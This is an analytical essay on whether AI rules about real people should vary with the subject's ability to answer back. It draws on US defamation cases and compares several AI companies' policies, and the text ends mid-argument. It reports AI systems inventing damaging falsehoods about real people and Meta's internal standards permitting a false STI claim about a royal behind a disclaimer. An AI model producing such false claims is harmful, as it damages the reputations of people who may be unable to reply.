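# Should AI rules about real people depend on how well the person can answer back?

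## Rules about real people and the basics of defamation law

A real-person rule is any rule on what an AI model may say, write or depict about an identifiable real person, called the subject. People ask chatbots and image generators to summarise a minister's record, write a sketch about a film star or draft a complaint about a landlord, and the companies that build the models must decide which requests a model should carry out and with how much care. They could base that decision on the subject's capacity for rebuttal, meaning the practical ability to learn of a false or damaging claim, answer it, reach those who saw it and be believed. A president has a press office, while a schoolteacher may never learn of the claim. People disagree about whether that difference should loosen the rule for the president or tighten it for the teacher. The terms of this dispute come largely from American defamation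 law, which makes it harder for well-known people than for unknown people to win damages over falsehoods.

A developer cannot avoid the issue by writing no rule, because a model without one still answers questions about real people in whatever way its training left it. A model that refused to mention anybody could not summarise a trial or a history book. Models also produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's note for prospective plaintiffs, reports that AI tools already generate false and damaging statements about real people, and that early suits against OpenAI, Google and Meta are struggling because courts apply traditional defamation rules and often find no liability. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, which addresses companies, nonetheless recommends that developers prepare to be treated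 as the responsible publisher of what their systems write, and that they audit outputs that profile or summarise people. Each piece warns its own readers, so neither is much of a forecast, but a developer has to choose a policy before the courts settle the question.

### The model's own claims and requested content

A rule about real people may cover claims the model makes on its own account, content a user requests, or both. Suppose a user asks who a certain accountant is, and the model replies that she served two years for fraud. If she was never convicted, the model has invented the claim, and the user neither supplied nor wanted the falsehood. When a user requests a parody, a short story with a real person in it, an accusation or a fake photograph, the user supplies the purpose and often the claim itself. Webber Wentzel's *Who is to blame when AI defames* (2026), written from South African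 practice, draws much the same distinction between defamatory output that the AI causes and false impressions that people create with it, as in deepfakes.

Responsibility for a false statement may depend partly on how much the user contributed to it. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame* describes how an AI company might argue that its program is a drafting tool, like a word processor, and that the user whose prompts shape the text takes an active part in creating any statement of fact. The law firm offered this argument for *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about false statements that ChatGPT produced for a journalist. The argument is weak there because the journalist asked repeatedly about a man but didn't ask for false statements about him. It is stronger when the user dictated the accusation.

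A single text can also mix requested content with the model's own claims. For example, a user may ask for an angry post about a builder's missed deadlines, and the model may embellish it with a lawsuit that no one filed. The lawsuit is the model's own claim, even though the user requested the post. A developer therefore has to draw the distinction claim by claim.

### What counts as defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. It is called libel when written and slander when spoken. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide *Defamation* takes its list of elements from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. The plaintiff must show that the statement was false, defamatory and about them, and that the defendant published it to a third party and was at least negligent. The publication must also be unprivileged,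 meaning that it falls outside the occasions the law protects, such as testimony in court. Finally, the statement must either have caused "special harm", roughly a financial loss, or be of a kind that the plaintiff can sue over without proving such harm.

Only statements of fact can be defamatory. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea", but it found no constitutional value in false statements of fact. In *Greenbelt v. Bresler* (1970), as The Free Speech Center summarises it, the Court held that rhetorical hyperbole is not defamation if a reasonable reader would not take it literally. Some people argue that an AI system cannot state facts at all because it predicts the next word. Knowing Machines' *Can I sue a GenAI company for defamation* answers that the system's inner workings matter less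 than whether its output is presented so that an average user would reasonably take it as fact. Microsoft built generative AI into its search engine Bing and promised reliable results, so users have more reason to believe a Bing answer than a story generator's output.

In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to anyone besides its subject, and one reader is enough. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) argues that each response to a prompt is a separate publication, so an error that recurs across responses would count as many publications. The statement must also harm the subject's reputation, which a merely insulting or offensive remark does not do. The Digital Media Law Project, which wrote legal guides for online publishers, describes this harm as exposure to hatred, ridicule or contempt, a fall in the esteem of one's peers, or injury in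 one's trade.

Lawyers disagree about whether a warning that the model makes mistakes protects the company from liability. The UK Human Rights Blog argues that it does not, because American law has long allowed suits over damaging assertions even when it is clear that they might be false. Benesch, however, lists disclaimers among the circumstances in which courts have found no liability in the early cases. An appeal court may yet accept the blog's argument, but courts have not followed it so far. Lawyers disagree less about the elements of defamation. Bernard Rhodes, a media lawyer interviewed by The Daily Record (2025), did not expect anyone to rewrite defamation law for AI, and *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) observes that Walters lost on fairly conventional grounds.

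### Fault, and who must prove which kind

The subject's status affects the element of fault. In defamation, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care to establish whether a statement is true. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Proving Fault*, a court may consider how much research the publisher did, how trustworthy the sources were, and whether the publisher tried to verify doubtful statements or get the other side.

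Actual malice means publishing a falsehood while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is. Despite the name, it does not require ill will. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that, at the time of publication, the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true. According to the same guide, it is generally not enough that the publisher disliked the plaintiff, did not ask for comment, knew of a denial, relied on a single biased source or failed to correct the error afterwards.

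President Trump's suit against the *Wall Street Journal* failed on this standard. The paper had reported on a birthday letter to Jeffrey Epstein even though Trump called the letter a fake. The Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case just before the November 2026 election, reasoning that if a denial were enough to meet the standard, any public figure could block unwelcome reporting by issuing one. Trump has appealed. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) reports that the Court declined in the summer of 2026 to hear a challenge to the standard from the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, and that only Justices Thomas and Gorsuch called for reconsidering it.

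American law sorts plaintiffs as follows.

| Category | Who belongs to it | Fault the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public official | Politicians, and government employees who have, or appear to have, substantial responsibility for public affairs | Actual malice, for falsehoods about official conduct or fitness for office |
| Public figure (all purposes) | People of pervasive fame or influence, such as film stars and heads of major corporations | Actual malice, for almost any falsehood |
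| Limited-purpose public figure | People who joined a particular public controversy to influence it, or who are prominent in one field | Actual malice, but only for falsehoods about that controversy or field |
| Private person | Everyone else | Negligence in most states |

*Gertz* lets each state set its own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as it requires some fault. Sheer and Zardkoohi, in *Is the Law of Defamation as It Relates to Public Officials*, found that these standards ranged from simple negligence to actual malice.

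Two cases against the *New York Times* show how much it can matter whether the plaintiff is a public or private figure. In August 2026 a federal jury in Alabama awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a college basketball player whom the paper had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting. The *Times* had corrected the story within days and called the error "an honest mistake", according to the Associated Press's *Jury says New York Times defamed Ala. basketball player* (2026). The Daily Wire's *NYT Ordered To Pay Millions To College Athlete In Defamation Judgement* notes that the court had classed Spears as a private figure, so he only had to prove negligence. Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, sued the same paper over an editorial and lost twice, the second time in 2025. Reilly's *Sarah Palin loses her defamation retrial against The New York Times* quotes the paper's spokesperson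 as saying that "publishers are not liable for honest mistakes". That is about right when a public figure sues, but it was wrong in Spears's case. The errors and the juries also differed, so the results can't be attributed to status alone.

State courts disagree about whether public schoolteachers are public officials, public figures or neither. Being in the news is not enough to make someone a limited-purpose public figure. Sheer and Zardkoohi read the Supreme Court's decisions as requiring a real public controversy, not just a newsworthy subject, and an active effort by the person to persuade others. In *Gertz*, the Court allowed that events could make someone a public figure involuntarily by drawing them into a controversy, but said such people are exceedingly rare.

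### Liability afterwards and rules beforehand

Defamation law decides who pays after publication. A model's rule decides in advance what gets written. The two are connected, since a publisher who expects to pay will behave differently beforehand, and Sheer and Zardkoohi model how. Their publisher chooses an amount of checking, x, to maximise expected profit, which in simplified notation is

p(x)·V − C(x) − (1 − p(x))·q·D

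where p(x) is the probability that the statement is true after that much checking, V its market value if true, C(x) the cost of checking, D the damages, and q the chance that a false statement leads to a suit and a finding of liability. The publisher keeps checking until another hour costs more than it adds in value and saves in expected damages. If the best attainable profit is still negative, the publisher drops the story. Actual malice works on q. With a lower q more stories are worth printing, and, holding the rest fixed, each one is worth less checking.

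Little of this carries over directly to a model. A newspaper can raise p(x) by calling someone, but a chatbot drafting a post usually has only the user's prompt and perhaps a web search. The newspaper weighs one story, whereas a developer decides how to handle a whole class of requests, and a refusal does the developer little harm even when it harms the user considerably. A court also has a finished text, a known plaintiff and evidence about what the publisher believed, none of which is available when the request arrives. It is far from clear what "serious doubts" would mean for a model. There is also no single body of law to copy. Some countries hold publishers liable without fault, and in mid-2026 a German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI-generated search summaries because they were Google's own words, according to a headline on Techdirt.

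So the law gives developers reasons to weigh but no template to follow. A developer may turn the legal categories into status tiers, with different rules for different kinds of subject, as some companies do, but it doesn't have to. Even publishers who are subject to the law often ignore its categories in their daily work. The Student Press Law Center's *Four elements of libel law* (2001) advises student reporters to assume that every subject is private rather than try to work out who is a public figure. This is sensible for reporters because they can check their facts more carefully, but a model that cannot check facts would have to write less.

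### Four test requests

Four requests make it possible to compare the competing views on the same material.

A user might ask an AI for a satirical monologue in the voice of a head of government, who can reach an audience as easily as almost anyone. The monologue is unlikely to be defamatory as long as readers recognise it as satire. But if it has the leader confess to a specific crime, readers could mistake that line for fact if someone shares it without the satire label.

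Another user wants a blog post accusing a named town councillor of bribery but offers no evidence beyond their own word. An elected councillor is a public official and bribery bears on fitness for office, so the councillor would have to prove actual malice, and reliance on a single biased source does not normally establish that. A publisher who believed the user could print a false accusation and owe no damages. The councillor is also a semi-public person, known to a limited audience or for a limited time, and may have no practical way to reach the post's readers. But the user may be telling the truth and have no other help writing it up.

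The third request is for a crime story whose villain is a schoolteacher, identified by name, who is not publicly known. Fiction is not ordinarily a claim about real people, but a reader who knows the teacher and recognizes the school and street in the story may take it as an accusation. The model may have no record that the teacher exists, and if the user supplies only a common name, the match could be an accident.

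Finally, a user asks for a summary of what someone did to go viral once, years ago. The answer consists of the model's own claims, and it may include invented details where the record is thin. An accurate summary is not defamatory, even if the person would like the episode forgotten. If the summary is false, the fault standard depends on whether the person ever joined a public controversy and whether the public still has an interest in it. The Digital Media Law Project cites the case of a woman who had dated Elvis Presley more than a decade earlier and had since married and returned to private life. The court still treated her as a public figure for stories about that relationship.

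## What AI companies' rules say about public and private people

AI companies publish two kinds of rules that affect real people. Behaviour documents set out how a model should respond, and usage policies set out what customers may do with it. A customer who breaks a usage policy may lose their account, but the policy doesn't necessarily specify which requests the model should decline. Companies often revise both kinds, so the date of a rule matters.

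### OpenAI's rules for text

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version has one rule on privacy and another on abuse, and only the privacy rule mentions public figures (OpenAI, 2025).

Under OpenAI's privacy rule, the model must not give out private or sensitive details about anyone, even details already available online. It should be able to give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI counts a refusal on privacy grounds as a mistake. If the user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and suggest official channels.

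OpenAI's rule depends on what the information is for as well as on who the person is. In another example, a user wants a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details. Hardly anyone has heard of these agents, but OpenAI treats it as an error if the model refuses on the grounds that it is protecting "private individuals". The agents advertise their numbers for work, much as the mayor's office does. By contrast, the model should not compile the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees, even if that information has leaked. The rule does not define "public figure".

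It also gives no weight to how well a person can answer back. That is reasonable for a rule about disclosure, because a mayor who can address the whole city still can't make a leaked phone number private again. A reply might repair the harm of a false claim, but people usually object to a disclosure because the information is true.

The model may also handle private people's details when the user supplies them. OpenAI's example is a user who wants an alumni directory turned into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that reformatting material the user already has adds little risk. The people in the directory don't need to be well known or to have agreed to this use of their details.

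The abuse rule, as written, gives private people no more protection than public figures. By default, the model should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals, but a user can explicitly ask for it as long as the result breaks no other rule, such as the one against hateful content about protected groups. Users can do this because the abuse rule is at the "user" level of authority, whereas the privacy rule is at the "root" level, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override.

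The examples do little to clarify how far this rule goes. In one, a user complains that a colleague types slowly, and the model should sympathise without insulting the colleague, but the user hasn't asked for an insult. In another, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and it should oblige, but he has consented by asking for a roast of himself. None of the examples for this rule covers the harder case, in which a user wants a cruel piece about a third party who knows nothing of it.

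The October 2025 spec also covers the model's own claims about real people. OpenAI's list of errors a model can make while carrying out a task includes inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which social media might then amplify. The suggested remedies include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty, and they apply whoever the person is. Under this same standard, a careful model would in practice have to express more uncertainty about someone with a thin public record, because it has less information about them.

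The other rule concerns politics. The model must not write messages designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, but it may write persuasive political content about any politician for a broad audience. OpenAI's example of a forbidden message is a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The rule protects the neighbour as the letter's reader, but the model could still write a letter criticising the mayor for a broad audience.

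Under these rules, it is easy to decide how to handle a request for a satirical monologue by a head of government, but much less certain how to handle a request for a post accusing a town councillor of bribery. The councillor's conduct in office isn't private information, and the user has explicitly asked for a negative post. The spec also requires the model to comply with applicable law, which could include defamation law and its categories of plaintiff, but the model would have to work out how they apply. If the user's purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions, and OpenAI forbids it to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It could still ask what evidence the user has, since an accusation with evidence makes a better post.

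The spec describes OpenAI's aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the spec and that the public version may leave out some details.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI revised the spec several times over the following year. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes. That clarification matters for the bribery post because the user gives no evidence for its premise. OpenAI's summaries of these two updates do not mention public figures or the abuse rule.

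The revision of 29 October 2026 was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Those circumstances could include a person's fame or inability to answer a false claim, but the description mentions neither.

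In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. The levels of authority work as before, and users can still explicitly override user-level principles, though OpenAI dropped a user-level section headed "Love humanity". OpenAI also changed its explanation of what root-level rules are for, putting more emphasis on preventing legal violations and the exposure of private personal information, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz considers this a change for the worse, but notes that most of the key elements appear in both versions.

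That comparison makes a reversal of either rule unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes to the wording, so it is safest to treat the mayor example and the text of the abuse rule as the position of October 2025. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, which teaches a model little about difficult cases. The older mayor example has the same weakness, because almost any privacy rule would distinguish an office number from a personal one. It is much harder to say what a model should disclose about a person who went viral once.

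### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. The constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026 mostly describes values and asks Claude to weigh them, including privacy, creative expression and the safety of vulnerable groups. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible any harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. It should also consider how much its help adds to what is freely available and how directly it would be responsible for the harm.

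That list of factors doesn't include a subject's prominence or ability to reply, though reversibility comes close. If a prime minister can correct a false story by the evening and a schoolteacher can't correct one at all, the harm to the teacher is less reversible, and Claude would have a reason to take more care with the teacher. But this is an inference from a general factor, and it depends on whether corrections work. The number of people affected could be a reason to take more care with the prime minister instead, since a false story about a national leader may mislead millions of voters.

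The constitution also applies its honesty standards to Claude's sincere assertions, but not to performative ones such as a persuasive essay or role-play requested by the user. Claude would break these standards by inventing a criminal conviction in a biography, but not by writing a villain's confession in a short story. It would still have to weigh the story's possible harm to a real person with the villain's name.

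The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 is more like a conventional list of prohibitions. It bars harassment, the misuse of private information, and impersonation intended to mislead. These bans depend on what the user is doing and, in some cases, on consent or legal right. They do not set a lower standard for public figures.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids harassment, intimate imagery made without consent, and impersonating anyone, living or dead, to deceive. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. The policy has no separate category for heads of government, but a satire of one fits those exceptions more easily than a story about a named teacher because of the work's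 purpose and public value.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models is unusual in explicitly prohibiting defamation. Users may not generate defamatory statements or images, or impersonate someone without consent, authorisation or legal right. Because "defamatory" is a legal term, a court might read into it the usual distinctions between public and private plaintiffs, but the policy gives a model no guidance on them.

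In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on Meta's internal content standards for its chatbots, a document Meta confirmed was authentic. The standards allowed Meta AI to write an article falsely alleging that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added a disclaimer that the claim was untrue. They relied on that disclaimer, which anyone who copies the article can delete, rather than on the royal family's ability to reply.

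The acceptable use policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, prohibits violating a person's privacy or right of publicity and depicting a person's likeness in a pornographic way. In January 2026, after users had used Grok to make many sexualised images of real women, the social network X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to all users and made no exception for celebrities.

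### Images, video and voice

Rules for images, video and voice depend on consent far more often than rules for text do. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This rule would not prohibit an obvious cartoon, whether of a senator or a neighbour.

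OpenAI has also treated public figures as a separate category, but it has changed its mind about whether they should get more or less protection than private people. Its DALL·E image generators had safeguards meant to block all images of public figures. When the company added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it stopped blocking adult public figures as a class, citing the value of such images in education, history, satire and political speech. It let public figures opt out of being depicted.

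An opt-out prevents future images, whereas a reply answers an image that people have already seen. Both favour similar people, since a film star has an agent who will hear about the opt-out and send in the form. A schoolteacher has less need of an opt-out, because an image generator can rarely produce an unknown person's face from a name alone. A user would have to upload a photograph, which an opt-out designed for public figures doesn't prevent.

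OpenAI began with a stricter rule for video. When it released Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked depictions of living people unless they had recorded themselves and given permission through a feature called cameo. It did not require permission for depictions of historical figures. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request and allowed representatives of other recently deceased public figures to ask for the same. The original rule was not based on people's ability to answer back, since it gave the dead the least protection.

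When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024, it limited the model to preset voices recorded with actors and added a system to detect and block any other voice. These limits barred imitations of both public figures, such as a president, and private people, such as a former colleague.

Google has listed photorealistic depictions of celebrities in its developer documentation as a category for the safety filters of Imagen, its image generator, to detect. Such a filter restricts images of people because they are famous, which is the opposite of a public-figure exception.

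Some companies apply the same ban to public and private people. Character.AI, whose users create chatbots with invented personalities, prohibits impersonating public figures or private individuals. Adobe Stock, a marketplace for images, does not accept AI-generated work made with prompts that name real people. Adobe's ban covers everyone but mainly affects pictures of famous people, because they are the people whose likeness an image generator can produce from a name.

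### The rules compared

The last column of the table shows whether a rule gives well-known people less protection than others ("looser"), more ("stricter") or the same.

| Rule and version | What it depends on | For well-known people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Model Spec, privacy (October 2025) | Prominence, and the kind of information | Looser |
| OpenAI Model Spec, abuse (October 2025) | The user's explicit instruction | Same |
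| OpenAI usage policies, likeness (October 2025) | Consent, and the risk of confusion | Same |
| OpenAI images in ChatGPT (March 2025) | Prominence, with an opt-out | Stricter for those who opt out |
| OpenAI Sora 2 (at launch, September 2025) | Consent, if the person is living | Same for the living, looser for historical figures |
| Anthropic constitution (January 2026) | Likelihood, severity and reversibility of harm, consent and other factors | No fixed difference |
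| Anthropic usage policy (September 2025) | The user's conduct, sometimes consent | Same |
| Google prohibited use policy (December 2024) | Deception, consent and purpose | Same |
| Google Imagen celebrity filter | Prominence | Stricter |
| Meta Llama policy | Defamation, and consent or legal right | Same |
| xAI policy | Privacy and publicity rights, sexual content | Same |
| Character.AI impersonation ban | None of these | Same |
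| Adobe Stock ban on names in prompts | None of these | Same on paper, stricter in effect |

Fewer of these rules explicitly distinguish public from private people than the legal background would suggest, and not all of those that do are looser for public figures. The one clear distinction for text is looser for them, but it covers the disclosure of facts, whereas the American doctrine it resembles covers falsehoods. No text rule in the table lets a model be more careless with the truth about a senator than about a shop assistant, or harsher about the senator by default. Some social media platforms' harassment policies do allow harsher speech about public figures.

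Rules about images more often give prominent people extra protection. The reason is probably as much technical as moral. A generator trained on thousands of photographs of an actor can produce a convincing fake, and viewers will recognise the actor.

None of these rules lists a person's ability to reply as a reason for more or less protection. A company could derive that reason from Anthropic's reversibility factor or OpenAI's value of care, but it would have to make the argument itself.

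## The case for looser rules about public figures

The most readily available argument for looser rules about public figures comes from American defamation law. In three decisions between 1964 and 1974, the Supreme Court explained why it should be harder for a senator than for a shop assistant to win damages over a falsehood. A developer who wants such rules could borrow much of that reasoning, though some of it applies better to newspapers than to AI models.

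### Sullivan, Butts and Gertz

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) concerned an advertisement the paper had printed in support of civil rights demonstrations by Black students in Alabama. It implicitly condemned the local police and got several details wrong. The city commissioner in charge of the Montgomery police sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000 even though the advertisement never named him. Under Alabama law, the paper's only defence was truth, however careful it had been. The Supreme Court overturned the award and required public officials to prove actual malice when they sue over falsehoods about their official conduct. Its main concern was that critics of officials who have to guarantee every factual claim will also leave out some true ones, because they may not be able to prove them to a jury. In *Gertz*, the Court later described this as a need to "protect some falsehood in order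 to protect speech that matters".

*Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967) extended the standard to people outside government. The *Saturday Evening Post* had accused Wally Butts, a football coach at the University of Georgia, of conspiring to fix a game. In a companion case, the Associated Press had misreported former general Edwin Walker's role in a campus riot. Neither man was a public official. Walker had left the Army by then, and Butts's salary came from a private association of alumni, not from the state. But a majority agreed with Chief Justice Warren that the standard should cover people whose fame lets them shape events. Warren added that such people have about as much access to the mass media as officials do, and can use it to answer their critics.

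*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) dealt with someone less prominent. A Chicago policeman named Nuccio had shot and killed a young man and been convicted of murder. The victim's family hired a lawyer, Elmer Gertz, to sue Nuccio for damages. Gertz had no part in the prosecution and never discussed the case with the press. An article in *American Opinion*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, still portrayed him as an architect of a communist plot to frame Nuccio. It called him a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor made no effort to check these claims and added a note praising the article's extensive research.

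A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge overturned the award, reasoning that the actual malice standard protected any discussion of a public issue. Gertz could not meet that standard because the editor knew nothing about him beyond what the article said, and so had no reason to doubt it. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It treated Gertz as a private person, who did not have to prove actual malice to win compensation. He had published books and served on city committees, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and he had not tried to influence public opinion about the Nuccio case.

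Under the Court's rule, plaintiffs who show only negligence can win compensation, but they must prove actual malice to win punitive damages or damages that a jury presumes. This limit could affect the verdict for Kai Spears, the basketball player who sued the *New York Times*. The media commentator Kennedy writes in *Times v. Sullivan* that $7.5 million of the $9.25 million award was for punitive damages, and that the newspaper will almost certainly appeal that part.

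### Access and accepted risk

One of the Court's two reasons for treating private people differently was that they are more vulnerable to falsehoods. The first thing any victim of a falsehood can do is contradict it, and officials and public figures usually have more access to channels of reply and a more realistic chance of being heard. The state therefore has a stronger interest in protecting private people.

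The Court's other reason was that people in public life have generally accepted the risk of being defamed. People who seek public office must expect closer scrutiny, and the public has an interest in anything that bears on their fitness for it, including dishonesty. Most other public figures have taken on a prominent role or joined a controversy to influence its outcome. Private people have done neither, so in the Court's view they are also "more deserving of recovery".

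The Court called accepted risk the more important reason. In a footnote, it conceded that an opportunity to reply "seldom suffices to undo harm of defamatory falsehood", because the truth rarely catches up with a lie, but it still considered reply relevant. The access argument therefore requires only that a senator's replies work better than a shop assistant's, not that they work well. Even if they worked no better, accepted risk would remain as a reason. A developer who cites *Gertz* for a rule based solely on capacity for rebuttal is relying on the reason the Court thought less important.

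The Court also had a practical reason for using categories. If judges weighed free speech against reputation separately in every case, publishers could not predict the results and higher courts could not supervise them. The Court therefore preferred broad rules, though it admitted that the reasons for a rule will not hold in every case it covers. Publishers may assume that public figures have accepted the risk, even if a particular one has not.

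Justice Blackmun joined the majority partly because he thought it vital to have a settled rule, and partly because he thought the limits on damages would leave the press enough freedom. He had supported a different rule three years earlier and sensed "some illogic" in the new one. He wrote that he would have kept to his earlier view if the majority had not needed his vote. AI developers also need predictable rules. A model answers a great many requests, and users will reasonably object if it writes a harsh article about one senator and refuses to write the same article about another.

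### How the Court narrowed the category

In three later cases, the Court made clear that the looser standard did not cover everyone who had ever been in the news. A standard that broad would be hard to defend.

*Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) concerned the divorce of an heir to the Firestone tyre fortune. *Time* magazine wrongly reported that a court had granted the divorce partly because of his wife's adultery. The Supreme Court treated her as a private person, even though newspapers had followed the case closely and she had held press conferences. It reasoned that people were curious about the divorce, but it was not a public controversy of the kind meant in *Gertz*, and that she could end her marriage only through the courts.

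In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued a senator who had given a "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending to the federal agencies that funded the scientist's research on aggression in animals. According to FIRE's *Hutchinson v. Proxmire et al*, a summary by a free speech group, the lower courts considered him a public figure, partly because he had access to the media, as newspapers had reported his response to the award. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because he had gained that access only after the alleged libel and only to respond to it, whereas a public figure has "regular and continuing access to the media". The Court added that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making the plaintiff famous. By the same logic, if a chatbot's false claim about an accountant became a news story, the interviews she gave about it would not make her a public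 figure.

The third case, *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association* (1979), involved a man convicted of contempt in the 1950s for failing to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage. A book published many years later listed him as a Soviet agent. The trial court thought he had invited public attention by failing to appear, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that he was a private person. According to the Free Speech Center's *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association (1979)*, the decision means that private people do not become public figures when they are drawn into a public issue against their will. Wolston was therefore not one of the rare involuntary public figures that *Gertz* allowed for.

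These decisions strengthen the case for a status tier. The people who still count as public figures mostly sought a public role and can regularly get journalists to listen. Some access to the press was not enough by itself to make someone a public figure, since Firestone had given press conferences and newspapers had printed Hutchinson's response.

### What a model would do differently

The two reasons lead to different rules for a model. Under the access argument, a model may help with a damaging claim on weaker evidence if the subject can regularly reach the people likely to read it. This would apply to almost any topic, because a film star's publicist can deny a rumour about her marriage as easily as one about her contract. Under the accepted-risk argument, a model may be harsher and require less evidence when the claim concerns the role or controversy the subject chose to enter. This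 looser rule would cover a senator's votes and expenses, but might not cover their medical history unless it affected their work.

AI rules could also adapt the legal distinction between actual malice and negligence. For a public figure, the model could write the requested claim unless it has reason to think the claim is false, for example because the user admits inventing it or a search contradicts it. For a private person, the model could first ask what the user knows, limit the text to that, and leave out unsupported accusations.

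The concern about self-censorship in *Sullivan* applies strongly to AI companies, because they lose so little by refusing. Under a strict rule about evidence, a cautious developer would probably train its model to refuse to write many accurate criticisms along with the false ones. The users who most need help with such criticism often have no editor or lawyer.

Satire is another reason for a looser rule. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a television preacher and political campaigner, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, so it was not libel, but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover such damages over a publication without showing that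 it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The justices had a low opinion of the parody, but they saw no principled way to distinguish it from the savage cartoons long common in American politics. They also reasoned that a jury asked to decide what is "outrageous" would likely follow its own tastes.

A model that refuses cruel jokes about politicians is also judging by taste, but it applies the same taste to all its users. Under a rule based on *Falwell*, the model's decision would depend on whether readers could mistake the satire for fact, not on whether it was offensive. OpenAI's abuse rule leaves unclear what a model should do when a user wants a cruel piece about a third party, and the *Falwell* rule would settle part of this. The model should write the piece if it is about a head of government, but *Falwell* gives it no reason to write one about the user's neighbour.

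The argument for looser rules is much weaker for the model's own claims. The law tolerates some errors to protect people who are trying to say something true. If a user asks for a senator's biography and the model invents a bribery conviction, tolerating that error protects nothing the user was trying to say. A person's public status could still affect whether the model discusses them and how much it says about their public conduct, but it is no reason to check facts about a senator less carefully.

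### The four requests under a status tier

The satirical monologue is the easiest case, because a head of government sought the office and can reply to a national audience within the hour, and *Falwell* protects satire of the powerful. The model should write the monologue and make it as sharp as the user wants. If the leader confesses to a specific crime in it, the confession should be too absurd for anyone to believe.

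The two reasons conflict in the case of the post accusing a town councillor of bribery. Accepted risk favours helping, because the councillor ran for office and honesty is part of fitness for it. Access favours more caution, because a part-time councillor may have no regular contact with journalists. Since *Gertz* gives more weight to accepted risk, the model would help unless it had reason to think the accusation false. It could write the post as the user's own account of what they saw and heard, which would also make it more persuasive. But if the user is lying, the model will have helped spread a serious falsehood about someone who may struggle to answer it. Supporters of the tier have to accept some cases like this so that people can report real bribery.

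The schoolteacher in the crime story is a private person who has accepted no risk and may never hear of the story. The model can write the same plot with a different name and school, so the user loses little when it protects the teacher. Some state courts might class a public schoolteacher as a public official, but even then the looser standard would cover statements about the teacher's work, not an invented murder.

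Someone who went viral once would usually count as private too. Like Hutchinson, they probably had access to the media only while the episode was news. The model can summarise what reliable sources reported, but it shouldn't guess at what they left out. Someone who used the episode to start a political campaign would be more like a public figure.

### Is access a good enough reason?

Some of the best criticism of the access argument predates *Gertz*. George Rosenbloom, who distributed nudist magazines in Philadelphia, sued a radio station that had called people in his business "girlie-book peddlers". He had gone to the station to complain, but by his account the part-time newscaster he reached on the lobby telephone hung up on him. In *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia* (1971), a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. Its test depended on the topic instead of the person, and the Court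 later rejected that test in *Gertz*.

The plurality, led by Justice Brennan, accepted that a few very prominent people can command attention, but thought that even their denials rarely get as much coverage as the original charge, because denials are seldom "hot" news. For a minor official, or one who has left office, the plurality said the argument that public figures can answer back "loses all of its force". In most cases, it argued, a public figure's chance to respond depends, like a private person's, on whether the media stay interested in the story.

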